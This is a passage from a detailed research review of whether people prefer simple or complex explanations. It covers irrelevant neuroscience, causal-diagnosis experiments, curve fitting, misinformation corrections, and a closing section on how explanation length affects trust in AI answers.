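| Length and neuroscience, 2015 | Neuroscience | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Plain and technical terms, 2015 | Neuroscience | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Six sciences | A more basic science | 0.22 | 1.23 |

The gains are small, between about 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations. In every row, the quality of the explanation raised ratings more than the irrelevant material did, although the 0.32 gain from irrelevant material is nearly half the 0.71 gain from quality.

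Bennett and McLaughlin's *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,800 participants by Väth and colleagues' count. They describe the overall effect of adding neuroscience as mild but highly significant, and it varied considerably between experiments. It was stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing something was. Irrelevant neuroscience may therefore change how satisfied people feel more than what they believe.

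The persuasive effect of brain images has replicated less well than that of text about the brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried and failed to build on an earlier finding that brain images make information more credible. They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, which did not confirm the finding. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive.

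Väth and colleagues got mixed results with text. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, either good or circular, from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, while the circular one's went from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much from year to year that this pattern became clear only after about 400 students. The explanations also covered only one finding, and the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

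They then ran an online survey with 430 people and all 18 findings from 2008. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. According to their model's coefficients, it disappears somewhere between a degree in the natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. Which finding was being explained affected ratings about as much as whether the explanation was good, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use only four findings.

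### Detail as a sign of knowledge

People who respond to irrelevant detail may be reasoning sensibly. Someone who can name the brain circuits involved in a mistake usually knows more about it than someone who can't, and Zemla's Reddit readers tended to think that experts had written the complex answers. People also normally mention things because they are relevant, so a reader who sees brain scans in an explanation can reasonably assume that the writer had a reason to include them.

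*Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information* (Leong and McKenzie, 2020), a conference poster, reports two experiments that tested part of this account. In the first, 305 people read bad explanations and judged the speaker more confident when the explanations included neuroscience or statistics, though a speaker can seem confident without being knowledgeable. In the second, all the explanations included neuroscience, and 145 of 216 participants endorsed using it to judge quality. Those participants gave high ratings to good and bad explanations alike, while the 71 who endorsed ignoring it told them apart. People chose their own approach, so those who ignored the neuroscience may simply have been better at spotting circular explanations.

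Participants in the 2015 experiments sometimes gave similar reasons. One said that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". The experts' ratings also fit this account, because someone who can evaluate the neuroscience directly doesn't need to treat it as a sign of anything else. If the neuroscience is irrelevant to the question, an expert may even take it as a sign that the writer is confused.

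Other results fit less well with the idea that people take irrelevant detail as a sign of expertise. If they did, "parietal lobe" should have raised ratings more than "visual area", but it did not. Empty psychological padding raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did, even though it is a poor sign of expertise. Hopkins and colleagues also told participants that better explanations were more logically sound and asked them to judge quality on that basis. The irrelevant information still raised ratings, although signs of a writer's knowledge should matter less when people are judging logic.

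In all these experiments with good and bad explanations, the researchers could add the same irrelevant material to either kind, so readers could not use it to tell which was better. Detail can still be a good guide in ordinary life, where people who know more can usually supply more of it. It becomes a bad guide when writers know that readers reward it, because anyone can add a sentence about brain scans.

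### Telling good explanations from bad ones

Experiments have given mixed results on whether irrelevant material raises ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones. It did in 2008. In the 2015 experiment on length, the model that best fitted the ratings did not include this difference, and the Göttingen online survey found no reliable difference either. In the experiment with six sciences, the extra information raised online workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones from 1.71 to 1.80, but students showed no reliable difference of this kind.

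People could usually tell good explanations from circular ones. In the most direct test, Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people a good and a circular explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying. Participants could also answer that both were equal, so someone guessing at random would have picked the good one a third of the time.

| Which explanations included neuroscience | Chose the good explanation |
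|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

When only the circular explanation included neuroscience, people chose the good one less often, though still about half the time. Students accounted for most of this drop. Among online workers, the figure was not reliably lower than when neither explanation included neuroscience. When both did, people chose the good one 72.0% of the time, which counts against the idea that neuroscience works only by hiding circularity. If it did, people should have had more trouble in this case. Seeing the explanations side by side may have helped readers notice that the neuroscience was the same in both and look at what differed.

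The bad explanations in these experiments were mostly empty rather than false. One explanation was that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's, which is true but only restates the finding. Anyone who notices this can reject the explanation without knowing any psychology. A false explanation can give a specific reason and a plausible mechanism without any error in logic, so a reader has to know or find out that the reason is untrue. Being able to spot a circular explanation is little help with that. None of these experiments asked people to choose between a true explanation and a false one with irrelevant detail added.

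## Conditions that shift the preference toward complex explanations

People diagnosing an alien usually choose one disease over two, while people grading answers from Reddit give higher marks to those with more causes. The tasks differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Johnson and colleagues, who devised the plane-crash example, instead kept the task the same and changed one condition at a time in five studies with people they recruited online.

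### Two uses of one count

In the plane crash, the single failure had the higher prior, but the double failure fitted the smoke better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people generally expect this pattern. When they have no figures, they assume that an explanation with fewer causes has a higher prior and one with more causes has a higher likelihood. The researchers call these assumptions opponent heuristics because the first favors simple explanations and the second favors complex ones.

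If people use two rules, one favouring simple explanations and the other complex ones, they can rely more on one or the other as circumstances change. A simpler theory is that people have a favourite number of causes, but Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2017) object in *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation* that it is hard to say what that number should be for any given problem. The two-rule theory is hard to refute because some balance of the rules would fit almost any preference, so a fair test has to predict what will change the balance.

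Study 1 tested whether people use the rules. Participants read about elves who sometimes get feverish muffets or wrinkled ears. A Yewlie infection can cause both symptoms, Hepz's disease only the feverish muffets, and Aeona's syndrome only the wrinkled ears. Some participants judged priors, meaning whether a randomly selected elf was more likely to have only a Yewlie infection or both of the other diseases. Others judged likelihoods, meaning which of two such elves was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair), judgments of priors averaged −2.19, favoring the single disease, and judgments of likelihoods averaged 1.41, favoring the pair.

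Nothing in the problem made the pair of diseases a better fit for the symptoms. If each disease causes each of its symptoms 70% of the time, independently, each elf has a 49% chance of developing both symptoms. But participants were told only what each disease "can cause", and they may have assumed that a Yewlie infection usually causes only one of the two symptoms. Differences in wording like this partly explain why Vrantsidis and Lombrozo got the opposite result.

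The rule about likelihoods also looks weaker when people rate each explanation separately. In a supplementary study, participants rated the likelihood only slightly higher for the pair of diseases (7.51 out of 10) than for the single disease (7.10; p = .041). Their ratings of the prior differed much more, at 5.53 for the single disease and 2.95 for the pair.

### Causes that sometimes fail

When causes are deterministic, people don't need a rule for guessing how well an explanation fits the evidence, so Johnson and colleagues predicted that people would favour a single cause more strongly than when causes are stochastic. In Study 2, each participant diagnosed Treda and three similar creatures. The researchers varied how often the diseases caused their symptoms, but chose percentages that made the two explanations fit almost equally well.

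| How often the single disease causes both symptoms | How often each of the other two causes its one symptom | Chance that the pair causes both symptoms | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | −3.81 |
| 80% | 90% | 81% | −3.00 |
| 65% | 80% | 64% | −2.50 |
| 50% | 70% | 49% | −2.48 |

People favoured the single disease less when causes could fail, although they still favoured it strongly. This may be because they only compared the percentages. Someone who sees 90% for each disease in the pair and 80% for the single disease may think the pair is more reliable, forgetting to multiply the pair's two percentages. Johnson and colleagues reply that this mistake should have produced equally large changes at each step, but the preference weakened by 0.81 at the first step and by only 0.02 at the last.

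But the gap between the two percentages rises from 0 to 10 points, then to 15 and 20, so people who merely compared percentages should also have changed most at the first step. With 66 participants, the averages can't clearly show which of the two explanations is right.

In another supplementary study, one version gave participants no percentages to compare. The average preference was −3.57 when the diseases always caused their symptoms and −2.00 when participants read 80% and 90%. It was −2.90 when they read only that each disease caused its symptoms in "many, but not all" cases. So uncertainty weakened the preference for the single disease even without numbers, but by less than half as much. Comparing percentages may explain some of the difference. People may also have had better reason to favour the single disease in the vague version, since two equally reliable diseases give a symptom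 two chances of failing to appear.

The preference for one cause can weaken because people find that cause less convincing, even if they don't find two causes more convincing. When another group rated each explanation separately, the vague wording lowered the single disease's average probability from 79.9% to 71.5% but did not raise the pair's (38.1% and 35.2%). Only the exact percentages raised the pair's probability, to 44.8%. In a further study, which checked that participants understood the diseases to be independent and equally common, uncertainty lowered the single disease's probability from 76.5% to 70.5% and left the pair's at about 50%.

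In Study 3, participants divided 100% among explanations with one, two and three diseases. They gave the single disease 67.9% on average when diseases always caused their symptoms and 62.6% when they "sometimes" did. Johnson and colleagues compare these figures with a benchmark of 54.4%, which they calculate by assuming that one disease has probability p, two have p² and three have p³, and that these probabilities add up to 1.

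That only works if p is 54.4%, which would make each disease extremely common. If each disease affected one elf in ten, the same method would give the single disease a probability of about 90%, and participants would have underrated it. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is not necessarily the right answer, so the study can't show that people favoured one cause too much. It does give some evidence that certainty matters, because answers were further from the benchmark when causes always produced their effects (27.0 points against 21.4, p = .044). One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the table of results is clear.

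### Physical and social events

Earlier research had found that people think physical events have fewer causes than social ones. Johnson and colleagues tested whether this belief affects which explanations people accept, using three topics each from physics, biology, artifacts and social life. In one physics problem, ultraviolet waves show two abnormal patterns. A single "UV scatter effect" could explain both patterns, or two separate effects could explain one each. In one social problem, a volleyball team has good teamwork and positive reinforcement. "Collective Flourishing" could explain both, or "Mutual Trust" could explain the teamwork and "Precision Leadership" the reinforcement.

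Participants in Study 4 answered questions about priors and likelihoods. In Study 5, a different group judged which explanation was most likely when causes either always worked or worked 80% or 90% of the time. Negative numbers again indicate a preference for the single cause.

| Type of event | Prior | Likelihood | Preferred explanation, causes always work | Preferred explanation, causes sometimes fail |
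|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artifact | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

Every average in Study 5 favoured the simple explanation, but the preference was less than half as strong for social events with unreliable causes as for physical events with reliable ones. These results don't show that people were biased, because the problems gave no base rates and a single cause could well have been more likely.

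The results for social events are harder to explain. In Study 4, people saw no difference in the priors and thought the pair fitted better, so they should have favoured the pair. Johnson and colleagues suggest that stating percentages in Study 5 discouraged people from using complexity to guess the fit. But if the percentages made the fit equal, people had only the priors to go on, which favoured neither explanation. Either something else led them to prefer the single cause, or people judge a whole explanation differently from its parts.

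People's general beliefs about causes don't determine which explanations they prefer either. The researchers asked 73 other people to rate whether each event was more likely to have a single cause (−5) or multiple causes (5). The average ratings leaned toward multiple causes for both social events (2.97) and biological ones (1.62), but the participants in Study 5 favoured single causes for both. People may say that a team's success has many causes and still choose one from a list of two options.

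There were only three topics of each type, so the particular causes may also have affected the results. Trust and good leadership probably occur together in real teams more often than they would by chance. "Collective Flourishing" may sound like a summary of several causes rather than a single cause. A statistical analysis of the 12 topics supported the idea that general expectations work through priors, but the result was borderline, and 12 topics are few for such an analysis.

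Johnson and colleagues also excluded many participants from these studies. They dropped anyone who got more than a third of the memory questions wrong and, in Study 3, anyone whose probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. This removed 9 of 80 participants in Study 1 (11%), 14 of 80 in Study 2 (18%), 60 of 159 in Study 3 (38%), 66 of 240 in Study 4 (28%) and 89 of 479 in Study 5 (19%). Study 3 provides the weakest evidence of the five, because it had the highest exclusion rate and its result only just reached statistical significance.

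### How the causes are arranged

All these problems have the same causal structure as the Zorg problem. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo compared three causal structures and found that people favoured the simple explanation most strongly with this one.

The preference was only modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. For example, a safe may be open because someone used a master key, or because two people each used one of the two ordinary keys it otherwise requires. The problem about purple Gozo flies also has this structure.

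The preference for simple explanations reversed when the complex explanation named two causes that could each produce the effect alone. For example, a lawn may be wet because it rained and the sprinkler was on, although either would have been enough. Ockham's rule would seem to count most clearly against this kind of explanation, because it includes a cause that isn't needed.

If causes can fail to produce their effects, an extra cause makes the effect more certain. Zemla and colleagues think readers prefer complex explanations because they want that certainty. If so, the preference should disappear when a simple explanation makes the effect equally probable.

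Liquin and Lombrozo came close to testing whether people prefer complex explanations because a second cause makes the effect more certain. When they specified and matched the base rates and likelihoods, the preference for complex explanations sometimes turned into a preference for simple ones. This supports the idea, but because both were specified together, learning the base rates could also have changed people's minds. The same information weakened the preference for simple explanations in the other arrangements, as it should if people rely on the number of causes partly because they lack these probabilities.

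### How complex the event seems

Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer propose that people want explanations to match events in complexity. If so, people may prefer a simple explanation for aliens with two symptoms and a complex one for China's population. Lim and Oppenheimer found some support for this when a new group rated the complexity of Zemla's questions. Zemla's participants had wanted more complex answers to the questions that the new group rated as more complex.

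In the first study of *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, 286 people expected a satisfying explanation to be slightly more complex when a story had three details than when it had one (5.59 against 4.95 out of 9). The stories were about a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee. In the simple version of the university story, the only detail was that the university had entered a list of the top twenty. The complex version added two more, such as strong results for its graduates.

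Another 201 people wrote explanations for the same stories. Independent raters judged the explanations of complex events about half a point more complex on a ten-point scale. These explanations were longer, averaging 31 words instead of 26, but they did not cite reliably more causes (1.29 against 1.26). Across all the explanations, the raters' judgements of complexity correlated .87 with the number of words and only .45 with the number of causes. People may therefore judge an explanation's complexity mostly by its length.

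In the third study, 523 people rated how satisfying they found some of these explanations. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points out of 9 for events with three details, and by 0.24 for events with one. People therefore found complex explanations more satisfying even for simple events, where they should have found them less satisfying if they wanted explanations to match events. Lim and Oppenheimer accept that the results only modestly support their idea that people prefer explanations as complex as the event, and that they also show a general preference for complexity.

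The effect may be stronger for complex events simply because a longer explanation has room to account for all three details, which readers may find more satisfying. The explanations of simple and complex events also came from different writers, who could have differed in other ways.

The fourth study therefore gave every story two details, which were both good news, both bad news, or one of each. People expected more complex explanations for the mixed stories (5.67 against 5.15). This rules out the length of the story as the reason, but people still had good grounds for expecting more causes, because a mixed result usually fits two causes better than one. Good management could explain why a university rose in the rankings and attracted better students, but it hardly explains why its ranking improved while the quality of its students declined.

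The only study that measured satisfaction with actual explanations found that people preferred complex ones for both simple and complex events, and its explanations differed mostly in how elaborate they were. These studies therefore don't show that simple events make people prefer simple explanations. The number of details might explain why people choose one disease for Treda, but that is still a guess based on comparing very different experiments.

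### Fitting curves to points

It is often hard to say how complex an explanation ought to be, but statisticians have worked out standards for one case. Someone drawing a trend through scattered points can use a straight line or a curve with more bends, which follows the points more closely but may also follow their random errors. Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, describes two standard measures of this trade-off, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

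AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of points, and L is how probable the points would be given the curve. The best curve has the lowest score. With 41 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and about 3.7 to the BIC, so an extra bend lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that penalty.

In *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014) showed people 16 sets of 41 points, described as measurements of unfamiliar minerals. For each set, participants chose among a straight line (degree 1) and the best-fitting curves of degrees 2, 3 and 4. By both of the study's criteria, the right answer was degree 2 for half the sets and degree 3 for the rest, an average of 2.5. The 75 participants included in the analysis chose an average degree of 2.72, which was slightly too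 complex.

However, people guessing at random would also average 2.5, so uncertainty could explain part of the result. Participants chose an average of 2.59 when the right answer was 2 and 2.85 when it was 3, so they only partly distinguished the two cases. Guessing would pull both averages towards 2.5, but it can't explain why the overall average was above 2.5.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the same curves but moved the points so that every curve fitted about equally well, with the straight line very slightly ahead. The average choice fell to 2.12. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people prefer simple curves when complexity brings no advantage in fit. But the straight line was both the simplest and the best-fitting option, so an ideal participant would have averaged 1. Participants exceeded that ideal by more than in the first experiment, although guessing would again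 account for some of the difference.

In a third experiment to find the reason, one group rated how closely each curve from the second experiment fitted its points, and another rated how complex each curve was without seeing the points. People rated the straight lines the worst fit, at 51.5 out of 100, compared with about 54 for curves of degrees 2 and 3, although the lines fitted best. After controlling for actual fit, curves that looked more complex were still rated as fitting better. Actual differences in fit had a much larger effect, with curves through tightly grouped points scoring about 71 and those through widely scattered points about 35.

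This is more direct evidence than the elf study that complexity can create an impression of fit, because participants could see the points and the researchers could measure the true fit. But the complexity here is in the shape of a curve, and a curve with three bends does not have more causes than a straight line. Researchers need separate evidence to extend the result to explanations of why something happened.

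People may also be more open to a complex explanation when they are judging two finished ones than when they have to work one out alone. According to Johnson and colleagues, people who drew their own curves in earlier experiments made the opposite error, drawing curves that were too simple. That agrees with Lombrozo's suspicion that people rely more on simplicity when they come up with explanations themselves.

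Johnson later changed what the points were supposed to represent. People chose overly complex curves when the points represented minerals (2.77) or animal populations (2.70), but not when they represented personality traits (2.49). In the causal problems, people had been more willing to accept complex explanations of social events than of physical ones, so the personality result shows that they don't always prefer more complexity for social topics. Johnson suggests that people already expected a simple relationship between personality and happiness.

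### Manipulated and inferred conditions

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo point out that experiments in which people prefer complex explanations typically use different tasks and materials from those in which people prefer simple ones. Many popular accounts of the conflict rely on comparing such experiments. Among the experiments on causes described here, only Liquin and Lombrozo's reversed an overall preference for the simple explanation by changing one condition within the same experiment. Changes in the other experiments mostly made a preference stronger or weaker.

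| Condition | Pushes towards simple explanations | Pushes towards complex explanations | How researchers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: what people judge | How common the causes are | How well the causes account for the effects | Manipulated in Study 1 by Johnson and colleagues |
| Task: what people do | Choosing a diagnosis | Rating the quality of a written answer | Inferred by comparing Lombrozo with Zemla and colleagues |
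| Task: source of the curve | Drawing it | Choosing it from a list | Inferred by comparing separate experiments |
| Causal structure | Two independent effects that one cause could produce | One effect and two causes that are each sufficient | Manipulated by Liquin and Lombrozo |
| Certainty of causes | Causes always work | Causes sometimes fail, though people still favour one | Manipulated in Studies 2, 3 and 5 |
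| Domain | Physical events | Social events, though people still favour one cause overall | Manipulated in Studies 4 and 5, with three topics per domain |
| Apparent complexity of the event | One detail, though people still like elaborate explanations | Several details, or a mixture of good and bad news | Manipulated by Lim and Oppenheimer |
| Apparent complexity, as the reason results differ between aliens and Reddit | Invented symptoms | Real social and historical questions | Inferred by comparing separate experiments |

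## Short false claims against longer corrections

In most of the experiments so far, the explanations were either invented or could all be true together. Research on correcting misinformation comes closer to a choice between a short false answer and a long true one. Participants see a false claim and then a reply that disputes it. The reply is usually longer, because refuting a claim takes more words than making one.

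In a typical experiment, participants read a news report that says a fire started near some oil paints and gas cylinders, and later read that there were none. Many still mention the paints and cylinders when asked what caused the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, attribute it partly to the retraction leaving people without an explanation for the fire. In some of the studies they reviewed, the effect disappeared when the correction offered another cause, such as arson.

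A correction like that is longer than a bare retraction, but it replaces one cause with another, so it is no more complex than the original claim in terms of node simplicity. A correction can also become more convincing without becoming longer. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of a site in Iraq where officials had wrongly suspected weapons of mass destruction. They expect people to accept "it was a chemical factory" more readily than "it was a grain silo", because a chemical factory might hold some of the same materials.

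### The advice to keep corrections short

In the same review, Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that people generally prefer simple explanations, so they may reject a much more complex correction and keep the false account. Too many counterarguments might even strengthen the false belief, which they called an overkill backfire effect. They advised practitioners to keep their material simple and brief. *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts myths about climate change, said that corrections with three arguments reduced a myth's influence, while corrections with twelve reinforced it.

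There was little evidence for this. The review cited Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, among other work, to show that people prefer simple explanations. But her participants chose between short explanations they had not previously believed, so their choices can't show how people respond to a long true explanation when they already accept a short false one.

For the backfire effect, the review cited work by Sanna, Schwarz and colleagues, and from it drew the remedy of asking people to think of only a few reasons why their belief might be wrong. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason may conclude that there are few good ones, but reading a list of ten doesn't involve that struggle.

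Even coming up with more arguments oneself does not always backfire. In *When less is more and more is less* (2019), people encountered a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide and came up with either two or seven counterarguments. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, those who came up with seven ended up more favourable to assisted suicide, as the overkill effect would predict. Among people who don't enjoy it, the result was the opposite. So the backfire appeared in the people a long text should deter least. The topic was also a matter of opinion, so the counterarguments weren't correcting a false claim.

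The review contains one clear case of a longer message doing worse. Mock jurors heard evidence that the judge later told them to disregard. They convicted more often when the judge gave an extensive legal explanation than when the judge gave none. Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of being told what to think. However, judges exclude evidence for legal reasons, such as how the police obtained it, and it may still be true, so jurors who relied on it did not necessarily believe anything false.

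In teaching, however, thorough refutation seems to help. Kowalski and Taylor found that psychology students gave up more misconceptions when lecturers explicitly refuted them than when lecturers presented the same information without doing so. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that dissecting a bad argument carefully and at length may work where a brief list of myths and facts does not. Having plenty of time and an audience that expects to learn may help lecturers.

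### Two counterarguments or six

Ecker and Lewandowsky, who both worked on the 2012 review, later tested the warning about too many arguments. Flynn and Li report in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions* that Ecker and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments, showing people ambiguous claims with different numbers of strong, weak or irrelevant counterarguments.

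Four to six counterarguments reduced belief in the claim as much as two did, or more, depending on how strong the counterarguments were. Using more counterarguments never increased belief in the claim. Irrelevant counterarguments, which touched on the general topic but not the point at issue, did not reduce belief or weaken the effect of the relevant ones.

This is much better evidence about reading counterarguments than the review had in 2012, though six is half the twelve the handbook warned about. Flynn and Li advise communicators to give as many counterarguments as possible, which goes beyond what the experiments tested. They also caution that more arguments may not help when a claim is part of someone's identity or worldview.

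The claims were ambiguous rather than plainly false, so the experiments show that more arguments can lower belief, but not that this makes beliefs more accurate. Someone could use the same method to argue people out of a true claim. Participants could tell which text was the reply without a label, because a counterargument only makes sense as a reply.

Irrelevant neuroscience did raise ratings of explanations, but a reader may find a padded text more satisfying without changing her mind about the claim.

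Other experiments lengthened corrections without adding arguments against the claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe one in which people read a retraction either once or three times. Repeating the retraction helped only if people had also encountered the misinformation repeatedly, and even then the misinformation still influenced them.

In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested corrections that explained the false information as either a lie or an honest mistake by its source. In two experiments, they found no evidence that either explanation worked better than simply identifying the information as false. This goes against the 2012 review's suggestion that corrections work better when they explain why someone gave the wrong information. One possible reason is that explaining why the source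 was wrong does not tell people what really happened, so it leaves the gap unfilled. Participants in both designs knew which message was the correction.

### Detailed corrections in the meta-analyses

Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 effects from experiments with 6,878 people. They distinguished corrections that only called a claim wrong from detailed corrections that gave people new information. Detailed corrections were associated with a larger debunking effect, which is how much less people believed the claim after a correction than people who saw only the misinformation. Surprisingly, detailed corrections were also associated with more persistence, which is how much more people still believed the claim after a correction than people who had never heard it.

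At first this looks impossible. The table uses invented ratings of belief, from 0 to 10, to show how it could happen.

| Correction and claim | Never heard the claim | Heard only the claim | Heard the claim and the correction | Debunking effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief correction, ordinary claim | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Detailed correction, ordinary claim | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
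| Detailed correction, persuasive claim | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The debunking effect and persistence add up to the effect of the misinformation. If that total stays the same, a better correction must increase the debunking effect and reduce persistence, as in the second row. Both can be larger only if the misinformation was more persuasive, as in the third row. One explanation for the 2017 result is that researchers who wrote detailed corrections also tended to write detailed and convincing misinformation. Another is that the two associations came from partly different sets of experiments, because many experiments measure only one of the effects.

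In either case, we can't tell from the association what would happen if someone made a particular correction longer, because the experiments also differed in their topics and participants. A detailed message, as Chan and colleagues defined it, also contained new information, so its advantage need not come from its length. A short correction that names the real cause might work better than a long one that doesn't. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, said in an Association for Psychological Science press release, *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, that a brief explanation is largely ineffective. That claim is stronger than a correlation across experiments can support.

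Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of misinformation about science combined 245 effects from 75 reports. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not reliably different from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to Chan and Albarracín giving persistence a negative sign and pooling it with the debunking effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. If she counts the five pounds she didn't lose as negative and averages them with the five she did, she will conclude that the diet had no effect.

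The debunking effect alone was 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), so corrections did reduce belief. This was much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 that Chan and colleagues found in 2017 for misinformation more generally. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original calculation but found that the effect was significant when they used other methods of analysis.

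Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never claimed that corrections have no effect. They wanted to compare how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation (debunking) with how much of that belief remains afterward (persistence), and only 28% of the experiments had measured both. They also found that weak results seemed to be missing from studies of both debunking and persistence. The results looked more symmetrical when they pooled the two, which they count in favour of pooling. But persistence had a negative sign, so the two biases pointed in opposite directions and may have hidden each other.

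Detailed corrections also did better in the 2023 meta-analysis. But its pooled score rises when debunking increases or persistence of the false belief falls, so it can't show whether detailed corrections were still associated with more persistence, as they were in 2017.

Despite these problems, guidance has moved towards more detailed corrections. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the misinformation is wrong. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites evidence that long refutations appear to work better than single-sentence ones. It also repeats the recommendation that an alternative explanation should be about as complex as the misinformation it replaces.

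### Easy wording

The older advice treated short corrections and easy ones as much the same thing. Skeptical Science supported its warning about too many arguments by noting that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, for example when the print contrasts better with the background. Changing the contrast doesn't change the words, the length or the number of causes, so this is evidence that ease matters but not that brevity does.

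Scharrer and colleagues study a related tendency called the easiness effect. Lay readers agree more with scientific claims when the text is accessible, and they rely more on their own judgement after reading it. This is a problem when the subject needs expertise, because a reader may understand every sentence of a clear article about a new drug and still be unable to tell whether the trials behind it were any good. The effect concerns how people judge claims in easy or difficult texts, so it does not depend on their knowing that one message corrects another.

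Accessible writing is often longer. "Myocardial infarction" is two words. "Part of the heart muscle died because a clot blocked its blood supply" is thirteen, but it names a cause and is much easier to follow. A dense technical sentence can be short, cite only one cause, and still be too hard for most readers. The follow-up to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's 2022 study suggested that the number of causes can also matter less than how easy they are to follow.

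A correction can therefore be both clear and thorough. Flynn and Li recommend presenting many relevant counterarguments in an accessible form, which follows the handbook's advice about clarity but not its advice about the number of arguments. Clear writing would help a false claim just as much, though, so readers can't tell which side is right by how easy it is to understand.

### Knowing which message is the correction

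In most of these experiments, readers knew which text was the correction, whatever its length, and so could infer that somebody had checked the earlier claim and found it wrong. If a longer reply does well in an experiment on misinformation, part of its success may come from that knowledge. A juror hearing two expert witnesses, or a judge in an AI debate, doesn't have it, because each side says that the other is mistaken.

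People who read a correction can later forget that it called a claim false. In one study that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, people read a handout that labeled statements as myths or facts. Half an hour later, they mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen the handout. This result may not be typical, because later reviewers have concluded that corrections can safely repeat a myth as long as they clearly pair it with the truth.

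Suspicion may also protect people who have no label to rely on. Inadmissible evidence usually influenced mock jurors, even when they said it had not, but they resisted it when researchers made them suspicious of the prosecutor's motives. Someone who knows that one of two answers is false already has a reason to be suspicious, though that reason applies equally to both answers.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* comes closer to a contest between two sides. Audiences followed a public discussion in which a science denier faced one or more people defending the science. Adding more defenders did not reliably reduce the denier's influence. The researchers found tentative evidence that successfully rebutting the denier's message did, and set out to test this in a second experiment. They varied the number of speakers rather than the length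 of the answers, but the first result suggests that when an audience hears both sides, adding more arguments for the true one is not enough.

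## How people and AI judges treat the length of AI answers and debate arguments

People reading an AI system's answer are rarely told whether it is correct. If they don't know the subject, they have to go by the answer itself, including its length and detail. In a debate, a person or sometimes another AI system judges arguments for two answers, one true and one false. Researchers have tested how length affects people's confidence in single answers, but in debates they have usually limited how much each side can write.

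### Long and short explanations of one answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust an AI answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. A language model chose an answer to each question, then wrote an explanation for that answer. Participants read the question, answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

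In the experiment on length, 179 people in the United States each judged 40 questions. The researchers prompted the models for three lengths of explanation and three degrees of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, with no reason.

| Model and type of question | Participants | Long explanation, median words | Short explanation, median words | No reason, median words |
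|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%, so participants saw many wrong answers.

People were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than with a short one, and more confident with a short one than with none. The evidence for both differences is strong. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affect confidence differently as they would be if the effects were the same. For short explanations versus none, the ratio was more than 100. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not how much confidence the explanations add.

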